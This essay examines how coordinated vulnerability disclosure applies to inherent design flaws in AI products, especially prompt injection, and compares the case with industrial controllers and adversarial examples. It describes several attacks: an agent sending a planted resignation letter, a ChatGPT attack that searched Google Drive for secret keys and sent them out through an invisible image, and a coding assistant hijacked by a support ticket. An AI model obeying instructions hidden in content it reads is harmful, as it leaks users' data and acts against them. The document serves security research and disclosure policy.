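# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and design flaws in AI products

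## How coordinated disclosure works and what makes a flaw one of design

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual procedure for handling a security flaw that an outsider finds in a vendor's software. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can act on it, both sides keep quiet for an agreed time, and then they publish. The procedure was developed for flaws that a vendor can repair. Some flaws that researchers now find in AI products have no known repair, and for these the purpose of the quiet period is much less clear.

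Suppose a researcher tests an AI email assistant that can read a user's inbox and answer messages. She sends it a message containing a hidden instruction and asks it to summarise the inbox, but it follows the hidden instruction instead. If she reported that exact message, the vendor could block it. But the underlying language model takes in the user's request and the contents of the inbox as one run of text, and no patch makes it reliably distinguish instructions from data. This raises the question of whether she should report the flaw privately and wait, and what she would be waiting for.

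*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found while testing the agent built into the Atlas browser. An email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. Criminals have since used similar attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails that target both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

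### From private report to public advisory

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes how the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University practises coordinated disclosure. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a system's security policy, written or unwritten. It lists design decisions as well as coding defects among the causes of vulnerabilities, so coordinated disclosure has never been limited to programming mistakes.

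The process begins when someone, called the finder, reports a flaw to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. A finder who gets no answer, or who needs to reach many vendors at once, can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes reports between the parties and publishes its own notices. The vendor acknowledges the report, commonly within a day or two, and tries to reproduce the flaw, since reports can be wrong. It then decides how to prioritise the flaw against its other work and looks for the cause. A report often describes only one way to reach the faulty code, so the developers have to find the others before they can close them all.

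The vendor then aims for a fix, a change that removes the flaw. If a fix will take too long, the vendor can offer a mitigation, which makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves it in place. A typical mitigation is to switch off the affected feature. Householder and colleagues regard mitigations as a stopgap and prefer a full fix in nearly all cases. Advising people to avoid a product altogether can cause trouble for whoever gives the advice. In 2004, CERT/CC caused controversy by telling people to use a different browser after someone found a flaw in the most popular one.

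Publication takes the form of an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, who it affects and what they can do about it. In July 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued a joint guide for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. According to the guide, a good advisory gives the root cause and the known affected versions, covers both fixes and mitigations, and states whether attackers are already using the flaw.

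The advisory normally carries a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one vulnerability. An authorised organisation called a CNA assigns it. The CNA is often the vendor itself, which then also decides, within the CVE program's rules, whether the report describes a vulnerability. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries with a CVE identifier, and that commercial scanners tend to identify a program's version and look up the identifiers attached to it. Organisations therefore patch flaws that have an identifier. A flaw without one can be well known to researchers and still never reach the update list of the deployer, who carries out the last step in the process by installing the fix.

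The embargo is the period between the private report and publication. In 2017 Householder and colleagues put the normal range at 45 to 90 days and advised both sides to treat the figure as a starting point for negotiation. Researchers mostly agree. A working group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) surveyed 414 of them for *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. More than nine in ten wanted some deadline, but only 18 percent of those who expected one thought vendors should keep to it whatever the circumstances of the bug. Signs that attackers already use the flaw are a reason to shorten the embargo. CISA also warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently and each additional party told about it can leak it.

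Coordinated disclosure is a bargain in which the finder keeps the flaw private while the vendor fixes it. Publishing before a remedy is available can help attackers more than users, but staying silent indefinitely lets the vendor ignore the flaw. A deadline gives the vendor a reason to act, because a finder who gets no response can still publish. In the NTIA survey, more than a quarter of researchers had gone public because a vendor missed a timeline, and another fifth had considered it.

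A vendor that cannot produce a fix has no obvious way to keep its side of the bargain. The working group's definition of CVD is a little looser than the simple form of that bargain. Under it, the finder holds back until "a fix or other mitigation" exists, provided that the vendor responds and nobody has seen an attack. Much of the disagreement about design flaws is over how much "other mitigation" can cover.

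### Between secrecy and full publication

CVD is a compromise between two older practices, secrecy and full disclosure. Vendors often wanted to keep knowledge of a flaw inside the company, to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and they could use non-disclosure agreements to do so. Some finders responded with full disclosure, publishing everything they knew, typically with working attack code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. They could publish on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. They argued that users need to know what is wrong to defend themselves or choose a safer product, and that publicity helps users demand action, but publishing on these lists also gave attackers the same information.

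CERT/CC had been coordinating reports since its founding in 1988, and over time most vendors and researchers adopted the practice of giving the vendor some time before publication. Many people called this "responsible disclosure". Householder and colleagues explain that their organisation and others dropped the name because vendors and finders disagreed about what was responsible. Vendors thought it irresponsible to publish before a patch existed, and finders thought it irresponsible to patch slowly. The term "coordinated" describes what the parties do without implying that either is irresponsible.

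In the NTIA survey, 92 percent of responding researchers generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and only 4 percent typically went straight to the public. The working group expected its sample to lean towards people who already knew the practice, so the share of all researchers who use it is probably lower. Respondents who had departed from coordination mostly blamed poor communication with the vendor. Few seem to have objected to coordination in principle, at least for flaws that a vendor could fix.

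### Bugs, design flaws and inherent flaws

An implementation bug arises when code departs from its intended design. Spring and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a section of memory than it can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. The library was not designed to do this, so a programmer can fix the flaw by adding the missing check, without taking anything away from users.

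A design flaw is present even when the system works exactly as designed. For instance, the Bluetooth specification once allowed two devices to agree on an encryption key short enough to guess, and a nearby attacker could make them do so. A manufacturer that followed the specification exactly still built a vulnerable device. Spring and colleagues classify this case as a vulnerability of the protocol, which every product that implements the protocol inherits.

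A design flaw is inherent if there is no known way to remove it without giving up the function or the technology. The email assistant's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text is an inherent flaw, at least with current language models.

There is no sharp line between these categories, and in practice the cases differ in how difficult the change is. The Bluetooth flaw was fairly easy to deal with, since manufacturers could refuse keys below a minimum length. A 2014 flaw in an old version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic was more disruptive to fix, because browsers and servers had to stop supporting that version, which cut off older programs that supported no other. MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, is harder to place. Cryptographers learned to construct two different files with the same fingerprint, and no adjustment can make MD5 safe against this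 without turning it into a different algorithm. Each product that relied on MD5 for security had to replace it. The flaw is permanent in MD5 but doesn't apply to file fingerprints in general, so whether a flaw counts as inherent depends partly on how much one is prepared to replace.

Design flaws also tend to affect many companies at once. Vendors whose products share a faulty component can adopt a fix written by one of them, but when products share a flawed design, each vendor has to produce its own fix, and the slowest can delay publication for everyone. Householder and colleagues called such cases complicated and, luckily, rare. An email assistant can have both a shared component and a shared design flaw, because its maker may rent the model from another company and competing models have the same weakness.

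### Why prompt injection has no ordinary patch

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material that an AI model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The software developer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database can never interpret the input as a command.

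Nothing comparable exists for a language model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the similar names mislead even experienced security staff. A database treats commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. He suggests thinking of the model as "inherently confusable". Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to respect them. This helps, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), such labels "do not create a hard security boundary".

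*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves the point by combining three results. Once instructions and data share one internal representation, the model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from. Untrusted text also enters the computations that determine what the model does next. Finally, finite training cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the infinitely many ways of phrasing the same command. The proof covers only models that lack an enforced separation between instructions and data, so a different architecture might avoid the problem. Like the flaw in MD5, prompt injection is inherent to a technology that somebody may one day replace. But replacements for MD5 were available, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as a research problem and adds "if attainable".

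Mitigations for prompt injection have become much better. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports benchmark results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 5.5 percent against its predecessor, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* (2026) reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios.

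These large gains are evidence against the view that the problem is hopeless, but they are still mitigations in the strict sense. Zero successes in 129 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent, if the scenarios are treated as independent. The benchmark rate for Opus 5 on a single attempt was 0.2 percent. If that held for real mail, a message sent to 100,000 assistants would work on about 200 of them. Schneier thinks that prevention is impossible in general but is improving fast in specific cases.

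A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but normally the victim in prompt injection, so a public warning helps different people in the two cases. In its report on the safety testing of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it does not expect its safeguards against jailbreaks to be perfectly robust. It grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of them, which publication directly changes.

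An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to misclassify it, such as a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because a few pixels were altered. The input need not contain any instruction. Researchers knew about such weaknesses in machine-learning algorithms well before chatbots, but Spring and colleagues found no clear line of communication between those researchers and the people who run the affected systems.

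### Attack texts, permissions and models

People who argue about disclosing AI flaws often confuse three layers of a product: a single attack text, the permissions and connections the vendor gave the product, and a property of the underlying model. These layers differ in who can change them and what changing them achieves.

The attack text is the hidden line in the researcher's message. A vendor can filter it out or, better, train the model against it. OpenAI did this for its resignation attack and others of the same class, and shipped the new version of the agent's model to all Atlas users. But David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. In July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traced all four attacks to the same flaw. An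 embargo on any one of them would have kept only that technique secret, because the flaw behind it was already well known.

An assistant's permissions and connections determine how much harm a successful attack text can do. David C writes that, in the worst case, the attacker can do whatever direct access to the assistant's tools would allow. To limit the harm, he favors a simple rule that a model's privileges drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's material. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then send mail or open private files, since nobody would let the stranger do so. Ordinary code can enforce this limit, so it holds even when the model is fooled. OpenAI uses a weaker measure of the same kind, having its agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. Such measures sacrifice some convenience, but a vendor can implement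 them, so a report about excessive permissions looks much like a conventional vulnerability report.

The model's inability to separate instructions from data is harder to fix. The maker of an email assistant who rents the model cannot change it, and the model's developer can so far only make failures rarer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the separation has to be enforced outside the model, so the fix again depends on the assistant's permissions. Even a perfect model would leave some risk because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, false data can do damage even when the agent follows no foreign instruction. For example, an assistant that ignores every hidden command may still pay an invoice into the account number that a forged email supplied.

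One test message may therefore give the researcher several findings. If the assistant forwarded private mail to an outside address without asking, the vendor can add a confirmation step, and an embargo can last until that fix is released. If she has shown only that the model confuses data with instructions, she has confirmed what is already in the literature, and neither she nor the vendor can say when an embargo would end.

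People disagree about what she should do. Some say she should publish at once, because no fix is coming and silence leaves users exposed and uninformed. Others, including vendors, say that a product doing what its designers intended has no vulnerability to report, and that the behaviour should be documented as a known limit. A third group says she should still give vendors and users advance notice, because they can use the time to limit the damage even if nobody can remove the flaw.

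## The case for publishing design flaws without an embargo

The argument for publishing immediately is that an embargo seems to achieve nothing if no fix is coming. Michael Bargury, a security researcher who specialises in attacks on AI assistants, made this argument about prompt injection in April 2025. Researchers who test industrial equipment had acted on much the same reasoning thirteen years earlier.

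### Bargury's argument about prompt injection

By early 2025, AI vendors had set up programmes for reporting successful prompt injections privately. Bargury welcomed the programmes, but in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) he disputed the implication that a researcher who shares a working attack in public has behaved badly.

Bargury starts from the premise that nobody can fix prompt injection. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem" a year later. Bargury infers that blocking one prompt protects users only briefly, because someone will find another, often on the same day. That same-day timing fits the assistants of 2025 better than the most resistant models of 2026, which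 are harder to attack. But collecting attacks doesn't reliably reduce the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training agents on more attack prompts made them easier to hijack.

Bargury also thinks calling a reported injection "fixed" does harm, because defenders relax while the weakness remains. His own results four months later illustrate this. In *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), he described an attack on ChatGPT that worked on anyone who had connected it to Google Drive. With only the victim's email address, an attacker could make ChatGPT search the drive for the secret keys that programs use to log in to other services, then send them out. OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111. Bargury recorded the outcome as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", which is a much narrower claim than "fixed". Attacks his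 team had shown on Microsoft Copilot the year before still worked.

A more capable agent is also more useful to whoever hijacks it, so every vendor chooses a balance between power and risk, and users have to live with that choice. Bargury argues that organisations can't judge that balance without vivid examples of what goes wrong, and that vendors won't hold back a powerful feature for safety's sake unless the public is watching. If vendors keep successful attacks private, organisations don't see those examples and the public can't apply that pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* gives some support to this worry.

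He therefore proposes that researchers treat successful prompts as they treat malware. Any general-purpose operating system will run harmful programs, and nobody regards each new one as a flaw in Windows or macOS. Researchers who find a new malicious program publish its hash (the file's fingerprint) as soon as they can, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting. Other people's security software can then recognise the program, but nobody claims that blocking one hash has fixed malware in general.

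Bargury makes an exception for risky architectural choices that a vendor made without realising it, which he thinks are worth disclosing to the vendor. For example, if an email assistant can forward private mail to strangers because its designers never considered the possibility, the researcher should report that capability, which matters much more than the particular prompt she used to show it.

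### Project Basecamp

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. In the early 2010s, most PLCs carried out any command they received over the network, without checking who had sent it. Dale Peterson, the founder of the security firm Digital Bond, called them "insecure by design".

Peterson explained in Digital Bond's *Insecure By Design* (2013) why this was so hard to fix. An attacker sends the same commands that engineers send every day, so blocking the attacker means blocking the engineers. Many PLCs have a physical key switch that can stop anyone from changing the controller's program over the network, but then the operator has to send an employee to a distant site for every change. If the switch is set so that engineers can change the program from the office, any attacker who can reach the device can change it too.

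In January 2012, Digital Bond presented Project Basecamp at its own conference. Six researchers had tested seven controllers, one of which stopped working early on. According to Digital Bond's *PLC Security*, they found backdoors, badly stored passwords, and ways to replace a controller's program. The firm released a module that retrieved passwords from General Electric's D20ME controller. The module ran on Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks. The firm also released plugins for a vulnerability scanner so that owners could check their own equipment. Three more attack modules followed in April. According to Dark Reading's *Project Basecamp Releases New Metasploit Exploit Modules* (2012), one of them imitated Stuxnet, the worm that had sabotaged industrial equipment by loading a rogue program into its controllers.

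Peterson released working attacks because ten years of quiet warnings had achieved almost nothing. The D20ME used a processor from 1987 and an operating system that its maker had stopped supporting in 1999, and GE had told customers in 2010 that it would not address the product's security problems. In Digital Bond's *Project Basecamp* (2012), Peterson compared the release to Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone in a coffee shop take over other customers' Facebook or Twitter sessions. Researchers had described that weakness more than two years earlier, but the websites did not act until Firesheep caused an outcry. They soon offered encrypted connections and then made them the default. Peterson hoped that the executives who ran power and water systems would see an attack for themselves and then demand, and pay for, better controllers. He did not expect to shame PLC vendors into acting.

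Reid Wightman, who led the project, was franker about the risk. He expected someone to misuse the tools soon and wrote that he was losing sleep over it (Wightman, 2012). He was certain that governments, the most dangerous attackers, had already found these weaknesses and would learn nothing from the release. Less skilled attackers would learn something, but to do serious damage they would also need to understand the industrial process behind the controller. Few of them did yet, though more might in five or ten years. Wightman concluded that some clumsy attacks now, while they could still push the industry to change, were better than capable attacks later on the same equipment.

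The objections began at the conference. Threatpost's *More from Basecamp* records that an official from ICS-CERT, the American government's response team for industrial control systems, questioned Peterson there about going public before notifying vendors. The next day the agency issued *ICS-ALERT-12-020-01* (2012), which warned that the modules could let less skilled people attack the controllers and that publishing before mitigations exist may put the public at "avoidable risk". A sympathetic blogger at Chemical Facility Security News pointed out that the vendors had known of the weaknesses all along and that owners and inspectors could now test for them, but also told Peterson that his team had significantly lowered the knowledge an attacker needed and that he deserved the criticism for it.

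Eric Byres, another specialist in industrial security, doubted that publicity would work. In Tofino Security's *S4 SCADA Security Symposium Takeaway*, he cited a count of 364 publicly known flaws in industrial systems, of which fewer than half had patches. He thought too many vendors had seen their flaws made public, noticed no anger from customers, and gone back to ignoring the problem. Peterson could answer that he was trying to provoke that anger, but many customers did not want what he was asking for. Control System Security's *Project Basecamp* (2012) describes an industry debate that spring at which equipment owners said they didn't want the cost and operational trouble of controllers that authenticate commands. They kept equipment for as long as twenty years and thought that obscurity gave it some protection. *Project Basecamp* questioned what harm another published exploit could do,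 since anyone could already command the devices and the exploit couldn't make attacking them any easier.

An attack took little effort for people who knew the protocols, but it took more for everyone else, and a packaged tool reduces that effort. Bob Radvanovsky, who had helped compile a list of half a million control-system devices reachable from the internet, agreed with Peterson that vendors needed prodding. But he told Krebs on Security (2012) that there were safer ways to get owners' attention than publishing how they were vulnerable, because regulation and cost make changes slow even when a remedy exists. He and his partner had taken their list to the government.

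The results were mixed. A week after the release, Peterson was asking "Where is the outrage?" (Digital Bond, *2012 Articles*, 2012). A year later, ICS-CERT closed its alerts on two of the systems that Digital Bond had exposed (Chemical Facility Security News, 2013). Private notice did not have a strong record in this industry either. When Digital Bond later wrote to 32 vendors whose products contained a flawed component, none had sent more than an automatic reply after two months.

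Basecamp was also a weaker test of the argument than its reputation suggests, because the researchers published buffer overflows as well as design flaws. A vendor can patch buffer overflows, so the claim that no fix is coming doesn't justify withholding them from the vendor. To justify that, Peterson has to rely on his separate claim that vendors ignored private reports.

### CERT/CC's note on adversarial examples

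Peterson had also suggested a quieter way to publish design flaws. In September 2011, according to *When is an actual vulnerability no longer considered a vulnerability?* (Weiss, 2011), the acting director of ICS-CERT said that a design deficiency counted as a vulnerability only if a patch could fix it. Peterson saw the practical difficulty of issuing advisories for such flaws, since a missing security check in a common protocol would require one for nearly every device sold in twenty years. In Digital Bond's *how should ics cert handle insecure by design* (2011), he proposed a single advisory for each flawed protocol or common design weakness. Advisories about particular products could then refer to it, and buyers could ask a vendor which general advisories applied to its products.

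In March 2020 CERT/CC did something similar for machine learning with its note VU#425163, which covers adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier. CERT/CC calls the weakness "a vulnerability in the algorithm". It comes from gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its errors. Any classifier trained this way has the weakness, regardless of who made it or how carefully they wrote the code.

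The note defines the flaw formally. Let x be an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and y its correct label. Training a classifier f means looking for parameters θ that make the expected loss E[L(f(θ, x), y)] as small as possible, where L measures how wrong an answer is. For a neural network, finding the true minimum is usually impractical, so developers settle for parameters θ̂ that are good enough. An attacker can then take an input x that the trained network labels y and find a second input x′ such that

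|x − x′| < ε, while f(θ̂, x′) is an arbitrarily different label.

An attacker can get any answer they want by making a tiny change, ε, to the input. CERT/CC calls ε arbitrary, which is usefully read to mean that the change can be small enough for a person to overlook. It can't mean that any change will work, however small. If a photograph lies well inside the region that the network labels "cat", a small enough change leaves it there.

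CERT/CC gives three examples. An attacker can make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any chosen text, or make a facial recognition system misidentify someone who wears specially made glasses frames. In 2019, researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes by putting stickers on the road surface of a closed course. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing time.

The note offers no fix, but a developer could act on all of its advice immediately. It recommends adding such altered inputs to the training data, known as adversarial training, which it says makes attacks much harder but does not rule them out. It also recommends surrounding the model with other defences, and it names two kinds of proposed protection that fail once the attacker knows about them.

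CERT/CC notified no vendors before publishing its note, reasoning that the information was generic and described no specific instance of the problem. An embargo would have made little sense anyway, because researchers had been publishing on adversarial examples for years and the note itself links to free software for generating them. CERT/CC also had no short list of vendors to contact, since training by gradient descent is so common and, it says, vendors tend not to reveal which algorithms they use.

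VU#425163 is the best precedent for public notice without private coordination, because it warned everyone at once and gave attackers almost nothing new. But the owner of a facial recognition system couldn't tell from it whether that system was at risk or how badly, and CERT/CC left the fields of its severity score blank. CERT/CC's stated reason for notifying nobody privately also applies only to generic information, so it would not excuse a researcher who had found a new way to steer one company's cars from telling that company.

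### What a vendor can do before publication

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "nobody can fix this" to "nothing useful can happen before publication", and Bargury has supplied much of the evidence against it. In a July 2025 post, he distinguished soft boundaries, which depend on a model having learned to refuse, from hard boundaries, which ordinary software enforces. Copilot, for example, did not display images in its answers. Other assistants did, and an attacker could make them load an image from an address containing stolen data. His ChatGPT attack sent out stolen keys this way, through an invisible image. OpenAI can't make its model immune to injected instructions, but it can restrict which images the product loads. If it does so before publication, readers can't copy that part of the attack.

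Bargury points out that hard boundaries make agents less useful and that vendors under commercial pressure have been removing them. A vendor may therefore hear about a dangerous route and leave it open. This is a good reason not to delay publication indefinitely, but a vendor might still be able to do something with a few weeks' notice.

Basecamp supports the same conclusion, though less obviously. Peterson saw no need to warn ICS-CERT, but Digital Bond planned to give some consulting clients advance notice. Those clients could not fix their controllers, but they could check which ones an outsider could reach and put them behind a firewall before the attack tools came out. Other owners got the notice and the tools at the same time. ICS-CERT's general advice, to keep controllers off the internet and isolate them from office networks, was already familiar, and an embargo would have done little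 for owners who had ignored it for years. Timing matters more for specific measures. In its February newsletter, ICS-CERT (2012) advised owners to watch for attacks that used the new Metasploit modules. With advance notice, they could have had this monitoring in place before the modules were public.

Bargury's exception also covers more cases than it seems to. It applies when a vendor has made a risky choice unknowingly, but an outsider can rarely tell what a vendor knew without asking. When Bargury's team showed that a malicious support ticket could hijack the coding assistant Cursor and steal a developer's credentials, Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that users should connect only to trusted sources. Salesforce said that its engineers already knew about his attack on its assistant and were working on a fix, but would not say when it would be ready. Bargury got both answers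 by reporting privately, so his own rule seems to require at least asking the vendor privately before publishing a finding about architecture.

His narrower claim still holds. A vendor that already knows its assistant follows hidden instructions, and has decided what the assistant may do, learns very little from another prompt that produces the same result by the same route. An embargo on each such prompt would mostly delay other people from learning from it.

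### Malware and hosted assistants

The malware comparison works well for attacks that criminals already use. Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden prompts already in circulation, so defenders who shared them were catching up with attackers. A prompt that a researcher has just devised is different, because attackers may not have it until she publishes it.

Prompts also have no good equivalent of a file hash, which lets security software recognise a malicious file without giving the recipient anything to run. Anyone who can read a prompt can use it. Sharing only its hash would be safe but nearly useless, since changing one word produces a different hash. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Bargury himself agreed with OpenAI's security chief that prompt injection is like malware but wrote that "giant lists of bad prompts won't help". If he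 is right, the main benefit of publishing a prompt is that people understand the attack better, and a description of how it works may provide most of that.

The comparison also assumes that many people can act on what researchers share. Antivirus companies, employers and individual users can all block malware on machines they control. But a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT runs on its vendor's computers, so only the vendor can retrain the model, filter its inputs or change its permissions, and it can do so for every user at once. Bargury wrote that ordinary users could protect themselves from his Google Drive attack only by disconnecting the drive. Early publication is more useful to people who build their own agents. A company that has built a customer service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can remove the agent's access to the customer database the day a flaw is published.

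Researchers share malware, but if it gets in through an unknown hole in Windows, they still report the hole to Microsoft. Bargury draws a similar distinction for AI products, between a prompt and an agent's architecture.

### Known weaknesses and new techniques

Disesdi Susanna Cox also accepts that prompt injection is unpatchable but drew the opposite conclusion from Bargury's, arguing in November 2025 that researchers should stop publishing successful prompts. In Cox's view, an ordinary exploit becomes less useful as users install the patch, but no patch will stop a published prompt from working, and attackers can use software to generate endless variations on it. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied that defences which stop only 50 to 90 percent of attacks are still worth having, and that defenders build them by studying real attacks. He thought capable attackers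 already knew how to automate the search for variations. But he wrote that the testers he knows publish techniques and withhold the exact prompts that worked against their clients.

Both the disagreement and the case for immediate publication depend on what attackers already know. Bargury dismisses blocking a single prompt because attackers will soon find another, which assumes that they know how to look. Wightman was sure that governments had studied PLCs for years, and CERT/CC was describing a weakness that had long been written about publicly. In each case the class of flaw was old, and publication added an example, a tool or a clear explanation.

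Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) recounts how the company privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, when the attack was still new, and made the report public on 22 September, after the attack had appeared in the news. The flaw was equally inherent on both dates, so "it cannot be fixed" would have justified publication on either. But far fewer people knew in May that such an attack was possible, and there would have been much less evidence for the claim that someone would find another prompt the same day.

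A new technique within a known class falls in between. Even if everyone knows that an assistant can follow hidden instructions, a researcher may be the first to show that it does so without the user clicking on anything, or that a single email can plant an instruction that lasts through every later conversation. She could immediately tell the public that the assistant is open to this kind of attack, since that is already known, and withhold the working method while the vendor looks for a way to limit it.

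## The case that intended behaviour is not a vulnerability

A vendor may respond to a private report of a design flaw by saying that the product is working as intended. Anthropic gave this kind of answer to a report about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Vendors who answer this way argue that security teams handle repairable defects, and that known limits of the technology belong in the documentation and in long-term research. They don't usually deny that the behaviour can do harm.

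### Why vendors restrict what they accept

Security teams check and sort reports, a process called triage, which is worthwhile when it leads to a change in the product. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) explains why AI features fit this process badly. A tester can usually show that an ordinary program has departed from its specification, but a chatbot's specification is roughly to respond helpfully to whatever the user types. An unhelpful response may be something the model has always done, the vendor may be unable to fix it, and it may not happen on the next attempt.

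Google ran into these problems when it extended its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports, to generative AI in October 2023. Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that victims can't see and that change their accounts or assets, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks:

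- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to write rules for when two jailbreaks count as the same one.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and preventing them all may be infeasible.

Only the last reason depends on the flaw being inherent. The other two would apply even if each jailbreak were easy to block.

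Brown and Jaycox also say that reports about language models are hard to confirm. The same input can produce different responses, and closely related models can react differently to it. When Google's staff fail to reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, their test is wrong, or the behaviour appears only about once in a hundred tries.

AI reports within the limits Google had set, though, led to mitigations about as often as reports across its bounty programmes did. The company received over 140 in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to add a mitigation. This suggests that a vendor can accept AI reports without overwhelming its staff if it chooses the scope carefully.

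Google created a separate bug bounty programme for AI in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But the programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and it covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Google therefore seems to exclude prompt injection as a category while paying for reports of much of the damage it can cause. A researcher who found that a hidden message made an email assistant send out private mail would do better to report it as a data leak than as a prompt injection.

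Google wants people to report harmful or false content through the feedback function inside each product. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* explains that this function records the user's context and the model version, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. If retraining is the only remedy, a report is more useful to the people who retrain the model than to a team that issues patches.

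OpenAI used to make the argument even more directly. In its mid-2024 bounty policy, it wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sent them to a separate form. It also excluded reports that ChatGPT could run Python code inside its sandbox, an isolated environment, because this was an "intended product feature". The vendors' position is most reasonable in this case, because the feature exists to run code there and a researcher has found a vulnerability only if the code gets out. OpenAI also explained how to tell whether code was still inside the sandbox.

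Documentation also has an advantage over an advisory when a limit is permanent. People are used to advisories that end with an update, so they may assume that a new version has solved the problem. A company that deploys an email assistant needs to know, for as long as it uses the product, that the assistant may follow instructions in hidden text. Bargury made a similar complaint about vendors who call a prompt injection "fixed", although he concluded that researchers should publish more examples.

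Some evidence supports the worry about volume. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, saw prompt injection findings rise by 540 percent in 2025, according to tianpan.co. The number of programmes with AI in scope rose by 270 percent, so findings per programme grew by only about 70 percent. In a more serious case, Google paused its bounty for open-source software until 2027 after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Those reports concerned conventional software, so they don't show that reports of design flaws do the same damage. But software can generate working variations on a prompt injection with very little effort, and a programme that paid for each one would invite a similar surge.

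OpenAI has since partly changed its position. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the rules cover design issues as well as implementation issues if they could lead to material harm. The top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommended steps or mitigations.

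A hijacking attack must also work at least 50 percent of the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing rare behaviour, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that works one time in ten can still harm many people if the attacker sends it widely.

### Thacker and Miessler on where the vulnerability lies

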